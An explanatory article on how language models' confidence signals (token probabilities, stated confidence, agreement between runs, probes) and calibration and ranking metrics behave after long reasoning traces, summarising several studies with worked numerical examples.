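# What stated confidence and token probabilities reveal after a language model reasons at length

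## What is a confidence channel, and what makes one informative?

A language model's confidence is an estimate, taken from the model itself, of how likely one of its answers is to be right. People want this estimate so they can decide which answers to act on and which to check first. It can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, a percentage it writes next to the answer, how often repeated runs agree, or the numbers inside the network. Each of these signals is a confidence channel, and two channels can give very different values for the same answer.

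A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software that runs it picks the next token from that distribution. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x)=P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

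Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. Every other channel takes extra work to obtain.

Many models complicate this by first writing a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which they work towards the answer before giving it. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace; early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how these traces also try alternative approaches, check an answer and backtrack, with phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" that other models rarely write. Some models, such as Qwen3, have a thinking toggle, which turns the trace on or off without changing the weights. This helps in experiments because two separately trained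 models differ in more than the trace. Developers can often also adjust the reasoning budget, the number of tokens the model may or must generate before it answers.

### Five channels for one answer

Yoon and colleagues give the example of a trivia question whose correct answer is Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answers correctly after considering and rejecting Pericles in its trace. The discussion below uses the same answer to illustrate all five channels. Any numbers introduced with "suppose" are invented.

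The answer-token probability is the product above, restricted to the tokens that spell the final answer, with the question and the trace both counted as earlier text. If "Cleisthenes" takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, the product is 0.97. Longer answers get lower values simply because they multiply more factors, so researchers often take the $T$-th root instead (here 0.99). *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tests several related measures on models that read images as well as text. One is the average entropy of the answer tokens, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step. The trace tends to raise answer-token probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

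Stated confidence is whatever rating the model writes about its own answer. Yoon and colleagues instruct the model to solve the problem, then to reason about how sure it is, and then to choose one of ten bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". There is a hybrid that is easy to confuse with this. Welch and colleagues show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute

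$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

from the probabilities of the next token. They call the result self-reported confidence, although the model never writes a number. It is close to the measure that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, named P(True), and it needs access to token probabilities, which a written rating does not.

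Agreement is the share of runs that end in the most common answer when the model answers the same question $K$ times with randomly sampled tokens. If seven out of ten runs give Cleisthenes, two give Pericles and one gives Solon, agreement is 0.7. Counting requires a rule for when two answers are the same. This is trivial for multiple choice, but for free text, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used another language model to decide.

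A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the lists of numbers the network computes at each token, to predict whether the model's answer is right. Researchers train it on many questions for which they have recorded whether the model was right, and each model needs its own probe. An early, similar method is the P(IK) score of Kadavath and colleagues, short for the probability that "I know". A classification head on top of the model computes this score from the question, before the model answers. After training on trivia alone, the score could separate the mathematics and code questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

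The last channel is any signal measured along the trace before the final answer, such as the trace's length, the probabilities of its tokens, or the answer the model would give if stopped at that point. For the Cleisthenes question, Yoon and colleagues cut the trace off at each token, added the marker that ends the thinking, and recorded the answer and the stated confidence. The answer was Cleisthenes every time, but the confidence rose when his creation of the Council of 500 appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again once Pericles was ruled out.

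| Channel | What it measures | Access it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | How predictable the answer is after the question and the trace | Token probabilities | Nothing beyond the answer |
| Stated confidence | The rating the model writes | The output text | A few more tokens |
| Agreement | How often separate runs reach the same answer | The output text | $K$ full runs, often ten |
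| Hidden-state probe | What a classifier can recover about correctness from activations | The model's internals and a set of graded answers | Training for each model, then little per answer |
| Signals along the trace | How probabilities, length or the provisional answer develop | The full trace, and for some signals the token probabilities | From almost nothing (length) to one forced answer per checkpoint |

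Anyone who runs a model with public weights has all five channels. Customers of closed reasoning models have fewer, and in late 2026 they generally can't get the answer-token probability. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must omit the request for "logprobs" (the logarithms of the token probabilities) unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so at best a customer gets token probabilities from a model that is not reasoning. Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores the request for logprobs and always returns that field empty.

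Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's forum why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Someone, apparently on Google's staff, replied that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

Access to the trace also varies. Anthropic withholds Claude's thinking in its compatibility layer and offers a summary in its native interface, while DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought as text. Many users of closed models are therefore left with stated confidence and agreement between runs, and measuring agreement is expensive when every run includes a long trace. At the $50 per million output tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, one response of 10,000 tokens costs 50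 cents and ten cost $5.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence channel can be good in two largely independent ways. It is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, even if the values are poorly calibrated.

An example with ten answers, six of them right, shows the difference. One channel gives every answer 0.99, and another gives every answer 0.6. A third gives each right answer 0.95 and each wrong answer 0.85. The third channel's values are plausible, since Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning, put more than 80% of its answers to trivia questions in the bins around those two values.

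Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The constant 0.99 fills a single bin, with a gap of $|0.60-0.99|=0.39$. The constant 0.6 has a gap of zero, so its ECE is perfect, but it doesn't help find the four wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a channel can reach an ECE near zero by always giving the overall accuracy. For the channel with two values, the sum is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.85=0.37$. Putting both values in one wide bin lowers the ECE to 0.31 without changing the answers or the confidences. Papers use different binning methods (Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equally many predictions in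 each), so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

The Brier score does without bins. With $\hat p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the confidences equal the true probabilities. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is a decent overall measure but a poor way to tell which of the two is responsible for a bad score.

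AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ gets a higher score $\hat s$ than a randomly chosen wrong answer $x^-$, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr\bigl(\hat s(x^+)>\hat s(x^-)\bigr)$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Both constant channels tie on every pair, so their AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. The channel with two values orders all 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. If one wrong answer had higher confidence than all six right ones and the other three had lower, 18 pairs would be in order and the AUROC would be 0.75.

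The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) looks at the same ordering from the side of someone who discards doubtful answers. Discard them one by one, least confident first, and plot the error rate of what remains. Random discarding leaves the error rate at 40% on average. A perfect ranking brings it to zero after four answers. PRR compares the area that the channel gains over random discarding with the area that the perfect ranking gains:

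$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{AR_{\mathrm{unc}}}{AR_{\mathrm{orc}}}$$

Here $AR_{\mathrm{unc}}$ is the AR of the channel, and $AR_{\mathrm{orc}}$ is the AR of the perfect ranking, or oracle. Welch and colleagues prefer PRR because it depends little on the model's accuracy. Reasoning often raises accuracy, so a metric that also reflects accuracy can improve while the ranking gets worse.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | PRR |
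|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |

The constant 0.6 beats the perfect ranking on both ECE and the Brier score. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether the scores match actual accuracy. Welch and colleagues consider ECE less informative for deciding when to abstain, because many signals that rank well are not probabilities and well-calibrated scores can rank badly.

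Each side is right about its own use, but poor discrimination is a more serious fault than poor calibration. Anyone with some graded answers can relabel 0.95 as 1 and 0.85 as 0, which makes that channel perfect. The best relabelling of the constant 0.99 is the constant 0.6, which still can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination therefore matters more for judging whether a channel carries any information about a particular answer. Calibration determines whether a reader can trust the number as stated, which matters a good deal to someone who sees one percentage in a chat window and has no graded answers to correct it with. Even with graded answers, a correction that works on one task may fail on the next, as the trivia-trained P(IK) score did.

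### The picture before reasoning models

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated token probabilities when choosing among lettered options. Preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers people rate highly, made the calibration worse, though a simple rescaling corrected much of the error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) shows the same pattern within one family of 7-billion-parameter models. The version with preference training is significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one trained only on example answers are better calibrated.

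Asking a chat model for its confidence often gave better-calibrated numbers than estimating its answer probabilities. Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.140 on trivia for ChatGPT's answer probabilities and 0.068 for the confidence it stated. They had no token probabilities for the closed models, so they estimated answer probabilities from ten samples per question. In effect, they compared stated confidence with agreement among samples. Most of these results came from models that answered at once or after a short chain of thought.

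## Why does the final answer look almost certain once the reasoning is written?

A long reasoning trace changes what the answer-token probability measures. By the time the model gives its answer, it is predicting from text that includes its own argument for that answer. If the trace ends with "so it must be Cleisthenes", the final answer is easy to predict, whether or not it is correct.

### Where the uncertainty goes

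Before the model starts writing, its chance of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ is a sum over every trace $r$ it might write:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

The answer-token probability is a single factor from this sum, $P(y\mid x,r)$ for the one trace the model sampled. It leaves out the weight $P(r\mid x)$, so it doesn't account for the chance that the model would have written a trace with a different conclusion.

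Suppose that on some question 60% of the traces conclude A and 40% conclude B, and that the model then writes its trace's conclusion with probability 0.99 and the other option with probability 0.01. Its overall chance of answering A is

$$0.6\times0.99+0.4\times0.01=0.598$$

but the probability of the concluded answer is 0.99 after either kind of trace. It would also be 0.99 on an easier question where 99% of traces conclude A, and there the overall chance of A is 0.98. The answer token gives no hint of which question is which.

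Entropy shows how much uncertainty has dropped out of sight. The entropy of an answer is $-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(Y\mid X)=I(Y;R\mid X)+H(Y\mid X,R)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the model's answer given only the question. $H(Y\mid X,R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the trace is also known, and it is the only part visible at the answer token. The mutual information $I(Y;R\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that the trace removes. In the example, the total is 0.97 bits, of which 0.08 remain at the answer and 0.89 come from which trace the model sampled.

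Little uncertainty usually remains after the reasoning trace because models usually reach their conclusion within it. The algebra doesn't guarantee this. A model could weigh A against B, end its trace undecided, and choose only when it writes the answer, in which case the token probabilities would be split between A and B.

Three probabilities are easy to confuse: the chance that the model writes this answer given this trace, the chance that it writes this answer given only the question, and the chance that the answer is right. Users want the last one, but it can't be derived from the formulas, which describe only the model's behaviour and not which answer is correct. For example, over many questions with this 60–40 split, the more common conclusion might be right half the time and the less common one 30% of the time.

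| | Run that concludes and answers A | Run that concludes and answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing this answer, given the trace | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of writing this answer, given only the question | 0.598 | 0.402 |
| Chance that the answer is right | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A single run is then right about 42% of the time, while its answer-token probability is almost always 0.99.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) applies the same subtraction to the correct answer instead of the model's own, and tracks step by step how much a trace lowers the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. That uncertainty can rise while uncertainty about the model's own answer falls. If B is correct in the example, 60% of traces cut its probability from 0.402 to 0.01 while making the model's own answer nearly certain.

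Computing $P(y\mid x)$ exactly would mean summing over all possible traces. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* that the number of possible traces grows exponentially with length. Sampling many traces estimates the sum but requires running the model many times. Li and colleagues instead try to approximate it from one trace. They use the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each earlier token, to work back from the answer to at most ten important tokens. They then swap these one at a time for plausible alternatives and add up the resulting probabilities.

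Turning the reasoning off doesn't recover the sum either. It shows how likely the model is to give a particular answer immediately, which can differ a lot from how often it would reach that answer by reasoning.

The effect is clearest when runs disagree. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo 64 times on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The model is small and writes a chain of thought, but it isn't a reasoning model. Bahuguna measured the margin at the answer token, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely other letter. Margins are in nats, so a margin of $m$ corresponds to odds of $e^m$ to one, and the 0.99 in the example above is a margin of 4.6.

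In runs whose answer differed from the most common answer to the same question, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. At least 75.5% of these runs had margins above 10 nats, about 22,000 to one. These figures are lower bounds because the provider returned too few alternatives in some runs to calculate the exact margin. Bahuguna fixed the thresholds in advance and tested them once, on 69 questions not used in any exploratory analysis. So the model gives different answers to the same question in different runs, and in most of them it is nearly certain of the answer it is about to write.

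Bahuguna infers that the answer token merely reflects a choice that was fixed earlier, but the margins don't show when it was fixed. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, because Bahuguna discarded the comparison with a second model after 29% of its runs hit the length limit. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) give some independent support in *How Language Models Fail*, where they predict failure from the token probabilities in the first part of a trace. In some combinations of model and task, the prediction's accuracy peaks early and falls as they include more tokens, as it would if the model had settled on a path. In others the full trace predicts best, so early commitment isn't universal.

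### When is the certainty deserved?

The 0.99 is arguably correct as a forecast of the next token. If the trace determines the answer, that token should be nearly certain, and in the example above the forecast is perfectly calibrated because the model writes its trace's conclusion 99% of the time.

The trace seems to determine the answer in many cases. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning models after each sentence of the trace and forced an answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, confidence mostly stayed near its starting level or near its final level, and a single sentence usually moved it from one to the other. The largest single rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. They then changed 20% of the numbers in parts of traces on a harder set of problems. The model still gave its original answer in 61%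 of runs when they corrupted the text up to the decisive sentence and dropped the rest, compared with 95% when they corrupted only the text after that sentence.

This supports the objection, but only as a claim about what the model will write. The same number can be treated as confidence in being right only if traces that lead to right answers produce more certainty than traces that lead to wrong ones. The data from Scalena and colleagues can't show whether this holds, because they kept only traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5.

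Welch and colleagues studied this directly by giving open-weight models four sets of questions about images. The sets were OK-VQA (photographs and general knowledge), MathVista (mathematics with figures), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level exam questions) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming breeds, where reasoning should help little). Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL answered with and without an instruction to think step by step, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. The researchers also compared the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with its reasoning-trained version.

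Once a reasoning trace settles on a conclusion, the final answer tokens become predictable, whether or not the conclusion is right. This effect has been called implicit answer conditioning. In one example, a model reads a length in a picture as 3 inches when the correct value is 2. It makes this mistake with and without reasoning, but its confidence rises as the trace converges on 3 and ends up higher than it was without a trace.

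Write $\Delta s$ for the amount by which the trace raises the model's confidence in the answer it gives. The signature of the mechanism is that the average rise is about the same for right and wrong answers:

$$\overline{\Delta s}_{\text{right}}\approx\overline{\Delta s}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Welch and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by whether the model was right before and after reasoning. Answer-token confidence tended to rise in all four, including the group where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. On MathVista, they also computed the probability of the eventual answer at each point along the trace. The curves for right and wrong answers stay close together throughout.

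Text-only models behave similarly. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, on the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. They asked once for the letter alone and once for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning first raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

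That last comparison can mislead because probabilities can't exceed 1. Right answers start out with higher confidence, so they have less room to rise. Suppose reasoning moves a right answer from 0.95 to 0.999 and a wrong one from 0.70 to 0.98. The wrong answer gains more (0.28 against 0.049), but the right one still ends higher. On a log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, the right answer gains more (4.0 against 3.0).

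The equal rise that Welch and colleagues propose as a signature has a related weakness. If every answer gained exactly the same amount, the order of the answers, AUROC and PRR would all stay the same. An equal average rise is enough to make the number untrustworthy as a probability of being right, but it damages the ranking only if individual answers gain different amounts for reasons unrelated to correctness.

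Some evidence suggests that writing out reasoning can destroy useful information in the spread of probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models grade texts from 1 to 9, with or without a short explanation first. On one benchmark, explaining first cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, with grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers then used the average grade under each distribution to predict which of two texts people preferred. When the models gave grades, skipping the explanation worked better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% without the explanation when it graded texts one at a time. But when smaller models had to say directly which of two texts was better, they usually did better with an explanation, so what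 they gained from reasoning outweighed the lost spread.

### What in the trace raises the probability?

Welch and colleagues find that, among answers of equal correctness, longer reasoning traces go with lower confidence, probably because harder questions take more text. So length can't explain why one answer looks more certain than another. Adding text to a given trace could still raise confidence, and confidence does rise along the trace in their curves.

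The number of times the trace mentions an answer is a better predictor of that answer's probability. On OK-VQA, where answers are a word or two and easy to find in the text, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave higher probabilities to answers that its trace had mentioned more often. The correlation was positive across all the datasets and prompted models, and it persisted among wrong answers alone. Mentions had almost no correlation with agreement between runs or with self-reported confidence (the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer). These results don't establish that mentions raise the probability, since an easy question might produce both more mentions and a higher probability.

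The paper also reports an extreme case, in which the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned and answered repeatedly in the same conversation, with everything it had written still in view. Across 200 MathVista questions, the log-probability of the answer was clearly below zero in the first round and close to zero (a probability of 1) from the second round on. Accuracy reportedly did not improve. This is weak evidence about a single trace, because after the first round the model can copy an answer it has already given.

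Masking is the most informative of these experiments because it changes only the trace. Welch and colleagues took the cases where the 8-billion-parameter model's trace contained its final answer (3,900 on OK-VQA), replaced every exact occurrence of that answer in the trace with a mask marker, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The answers stay fixed, so accuracy does too, and any change in PRR comes from the confidences. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

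| Text before the answer | PRR on OK-VQA | PRR on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Trace as written | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer in the trace recovers about 94% of the ranking quality lost to reasoning, while the random control recovers less than a fifth. This is good evidence that having the answer visible in the trace makes the confidences rank answers less accurately, as well as raising them.

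On MathVista the recovery is only about 21%. Random masking there makes the ranking worse than leaving the trace unmasked, and Welch and colleagues suspect that it removes tokens the calculation depends on. Masking the answer may do some of the same damage, because if the answer is 4, all the other 4s in the working could be masked too. So the small recovery might mean that mentions of the answer matter less in mathematics, or that the intervention is too crude to show whether they do.

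Masking also can't measure the implicit part of implicit answer conditioning. If a trace describes a white dog with black spots, often kept at fire stations, the breed is clear enough even with its name removed. A trace full of gaps is also unusual text, so the probability of the answer after it may partly reflect how easily the model can fill the gaps. That might be easier when the reasoning is sound, which would improve the ranking for a reason other than removing a bias. The comparison with no reasoning is also less exact than the others, because the model gives somewhat different answers when it doesn't reason (59.7% of them are right on OK-VQA, compared with 57.7% when it does).

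This model's traces on OK-VQA were also short, averaging 49 tokens, while the reasoning-trained version's traces on MathVista average 1,373. With that much room, a model can state its conclusion, check it and restate it in other forms. Nobody has shown that masking exact matches would remove much of the effect in long traces.

An example from Fu and colleagues suggests that a reasoning trace can raise confidence without pointing to the answer. A model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It argued that all four are symptoms, then chose the correct option. Its probability for that option was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. One example can't establish much, but implicit answer conditioning doesn't obviously explain the increase.

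### Calibration suffers at once, ranking only sometimes

When nearly all confidences are close to 1, ECE is close to the error rate, as it was for the constant 0.99. This is true no matter how the confidences rank the answers.

Fu and colleagues isolate this effect by looking only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so its accuracy is identical in both conditions. On these questions, ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Over all questions, however, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11, because reasoning made it more accurate and a probability that stays near 1 looks better calibrated when the model is right more often.

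Probabilities near 1 can still rank answers by correctness. If every right answer got 0.9999 and every wrong one got 0.99, the ranking would be perfect. Saturation spoils the ranking only if the small remaining differences don't track correctness or are lost to rounding. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't distinguish a probability of 0.999999999 from 1, so anyone who wants to use these differences should store margins instead of probabilities.

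Li and colleagues measured calibration (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC) for nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where a constant confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 50%. The answer's probability given the trace had an ECE of 48.4% on grade-school mathematics, almost as bad as the constant, and 43.7% on harder mathematics. Its AUROC was 0.61 on the first set and 0.74 on the second, so it still carried some information about which answers were right. Their approximation of the sum over traces cut the ECE on the harder set to 25.8%, but AUROC fell slightly, to 0.70. The approximation lowered the confidence values but didn't make them better at identifying errors, perhaps because swapping single tokens in one trace doesn't produce the traces that take a different approach.

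How much the final answer's probability still reveals about its correctness seems to depend on the setting. Fu and colleagues give an example in which coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), however, reports a low correlation between accuracy and the model's confidence in its final answer tokens.

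For this model, the margin helps a little in choosing which questions to check, but not detectably in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question. Across all of Bahuguna's questions, 82% of right answers had margins above 10 nats, compared with 76% of wrong ones. The difference is small, but its 95% interval (1.6 to 9.9 percentage points) excludes zero. Between right and wrong runs on the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2.

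The trace may still help with that choice. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts off the end of a trace and has the model write it again. The model tends to reach the same answer if it was right, while a flawed trace often leads to a different wrong answer. According to Bahuguna, checking whether the answer recurs separates right from wrong runs on the same question better than chance in all 20 of the paper's combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.80.

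## How much do answer-token probabilities still say about correctness after reasoning?

After a model reasons, its correct answers often still get slightly higher token probabilities than its wrong ones. But these probabilities usually rank answers by correctness much less well than they did before reasoning, and on some tasks the difference disappears. They are also far higher than the actual chance that an answer is correct.

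### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Fu and colleagues first posted their comparison of direct and step-by-step answers to MMLU questions in January 2025. None of the seven models they tested had special training for long reasoning. Across all questions, the models' calibration changed as follows.

| Model | ECE, direct | ECE, with reasoning | Brier score, direct | Brier score, with reasoning |
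|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

ECE rises in five models and falls in the two from OpenAI. The two scores together also show how extreme the probabilities have become. These Brier scores appear to add up the squared errors over all four options, so they run from 0 to 2. Suppose a model always gave its chosen option a probability of 1. A right answer would score 0. A wrong one would score 2, with 1 for the option it chose and 1 for the correct option, to which it gave no probability. If the model is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, then

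$$\mathrm{ECE}=e,\qquad \mathrm{BS}=2e$$

After reasoning, the answer-token probabilities are about as well calibrated as a constant 100% would be. In all seven models, the Brier score is within 0.04 of twice the ECE, which is the ratio a constant 100% would produce. Without reasoning, the difference is 0.29 for the two Llama models.

The paper's title adds that models grow more confident "especially when they are wrong". This is harder to establish than the rise itself, both because of the ceiling at 1 and because reasoning changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers when it answers directly, five with a probability of 0.5 and five with 0.9, for an average of 0.7. If reasoning corrects the first five and leaves the others alone, the average for wrong answers rises to 0.9, although none of their probabilities has increased.

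This problem doesn't affect the questions where both prompts led to the same option, but the ECE on those questions combines right and wrong answers, so it can't confirm the title's claim. Welch and colleagues found nearly equal rises for right and wrong answers, so "also when they are wrong" would be a safer title.

The results by subject are perhaps more worrying than the average. On history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably. Confidence rose most mainly in science subjects, where working through the steps is more likely to help.

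### How much of the ranking survives?

Fu and colleagues measured calibration and average confidence, which can't show whether right answers still tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Welch and colleagues measured this directly with PRR. The figures below use the probability of the whole answer and come from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and its reasoning-trained version. They cover the full datasets, so they differ from those in the masking experiment.

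| Dataset | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model's probabilities are practically useless for deciding which answers to discard, although its accuracy is 80.3%, compared with 63.6% for the model that answers directly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is also lower, at 0.189 compared with 0.214, but this doesn't show that its probabilities are more trustworthy. Its ECE is almost the same as its error rate of 0.197, as it would be if the model were nearly certain of every answer.

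On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the set of expert-level exam questions, the reasoning-trained model's probabilities still track correctness to a useful extent, although the differences between them are tiny. Its ECE is 0.433 and its error rate 0.434, so its probabilities must also average almost exactly 1, yet its PRR is 0.357, about four-fifths of the value without reasoning. This is possibly because the answer is a letter. A model whose working doesn't match any option still has to choose one, and some of that uncertainty might show in the letter's probability.

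The 0.123 for prompted reasoning on the same dataset may be too low. Every answer is a single token, and the entropy of that token has a PRR of 0.376, three times as high. The 32-billion-parameter model shows a similar gap, with 0.124 for the probability and 0.303 for the entropy. When one option has nearly all the probability, the two measures should rank answers almost identically. Rounding could explain the difference, since probabilities that round to 1 are tied, while the entropy still includes the small probabilities of the other options. Rounding can't explain the MathVista result, where the entropy does slightly worse than the probability.

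When Welch and colleagues prompted four models to reason on four datasets, the PRR of the answer's probability fell in all 16 combinations, from an average of 0.51 to 0.20. After reasoning, it ranged from 0.010 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on pet breeds to 0.539 for InternVL3-9B on OK-VQA. Calibration, measured by ECE, got worse in 13 of the 16. All of the questions were about images, and a model can misread an image early in its reasoning and then reason correctly from the mistake, so the loss might be smaller on text.

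The best comparable figures for text come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025). A hallucination here is an answer that is false or doesn't fit the question, and a hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be one. In a first experiment, the researchers used the probabilities of the answer options as a detector on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) and MMLU.

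| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 72.4% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
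| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

After reasoning, the AUROC of answer-token probabilities for predicting correctness falls by 0.04 to 0.09 but stays well above 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, entropy over the answer options falls by 87% to 93%, yet the probabilities keep a fair part of their ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

The rows for Llama-3.1-8B deserve less weight. An accuracy of 97.7% on ARC-Challenge leaves only about 27 wrong answers out of 1,172, too few to estimate AUROC precisely. The 91.6% on MMLU is also well above the roughly 70% that Fu and colleagues' scores imply for the same model with reasoning. The two teams probably didn't grade the same questions in the same way.

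Comparing AUROC before and after reasoning also has a more general problem. If reasoning mainly corrects the mistakes that low probabilities would have revealed, the remaining mistakes are harder to detect, and AUROC falls even if the probabilities carry as much information as before. The masking experiment avoids this problem because the answers stay the same, and there was still a loss. But Cheng's figures don't show how much of the fall comes from each cause.

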